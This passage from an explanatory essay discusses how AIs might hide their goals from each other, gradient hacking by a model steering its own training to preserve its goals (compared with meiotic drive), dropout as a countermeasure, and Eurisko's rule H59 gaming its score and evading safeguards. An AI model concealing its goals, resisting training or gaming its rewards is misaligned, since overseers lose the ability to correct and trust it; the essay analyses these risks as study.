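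Dai replied that the AIs should base the deal on their original goals, which they could infer from records of how each AI was trained. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably have a good idea of another's true goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, since an equally intelligent rival would be as good at hiding its goals as the other was at finding them. Records of earlier behaviour might not settle the question, because a sincere change of goals can look the same as better concealment.

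Another commenter suggested that AIs might learn to open their internals to each other on condition that both do so. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union supposedly left some of each other's spies alone so that the spies could report that no attack was coming. Mutual access would help if an AI could prove that it had revealed everything, but this again raises the problem of hidden copies.

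### Gradient hacking and meiotic drive

If the AIs train the successor instead of writing its program, another way to cheat is gradient hacking. Developers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. In gradient hacking, a model or part of one would influence these adjustments to preserve itself or its goals. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, has compared gradient hacking with meiotic drive. She labels the comparison as speculation, and it concerns the training of a single model, not a merger.

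Elmore uses cancer as an analogy for a model that works out how to steer its training because it has goals to protect. Her counterpart to a meiotic driver is a circuit within a network that merely happens to resist change. The circuit needs no goals, because it persists when training fails to rewrite it. She expects this mostly where training doesn't reach part of the network, or where disturbing the circuit would increase the network's errors.

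She thinks genomes keep genes working for the organism mainly through recombination, which breaks up alliances between them. This probably overstates recombination's role, since the single-gene killers in fission yeast withstand it and unlinked suppressors account for much of the resistance to SD. She sees no direct counterpart in gradient descent. Recombination needs matching copies of each chromosome, in the organism and in the population, and a network's parameters have no such copies. The nearest equivalent she can imagine is a mechanism that keeps reassorting circuits so that they can't form cabals. She thinks training might produce one, but knows of no example.

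Two readers proposed dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each training step. A gradient hacker made of several cooperating parts would often be missing some of them, though one of the readers added that this could favour hackers with spare parts. Recombination can permanently separate two genes by sending them into different offspring, whereas dropout switches parts off only temporarily. If each of two circuits is off half the time, both are active in only a quarter of the steps, but they still end up in the same finished network.

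The same reader pointed to an older program in which part of the system did learn to cheat. Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, invented rules for making discoveries and scored each rule by its results. In 1983 Lenat described a new rule, H59, that had quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such cheating hard to prevent because the rules could change any safeguard he wrote. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that they couldn't modify. Reshuffling the rules would not have stopped H59, because it didn't need a partner to cheat.
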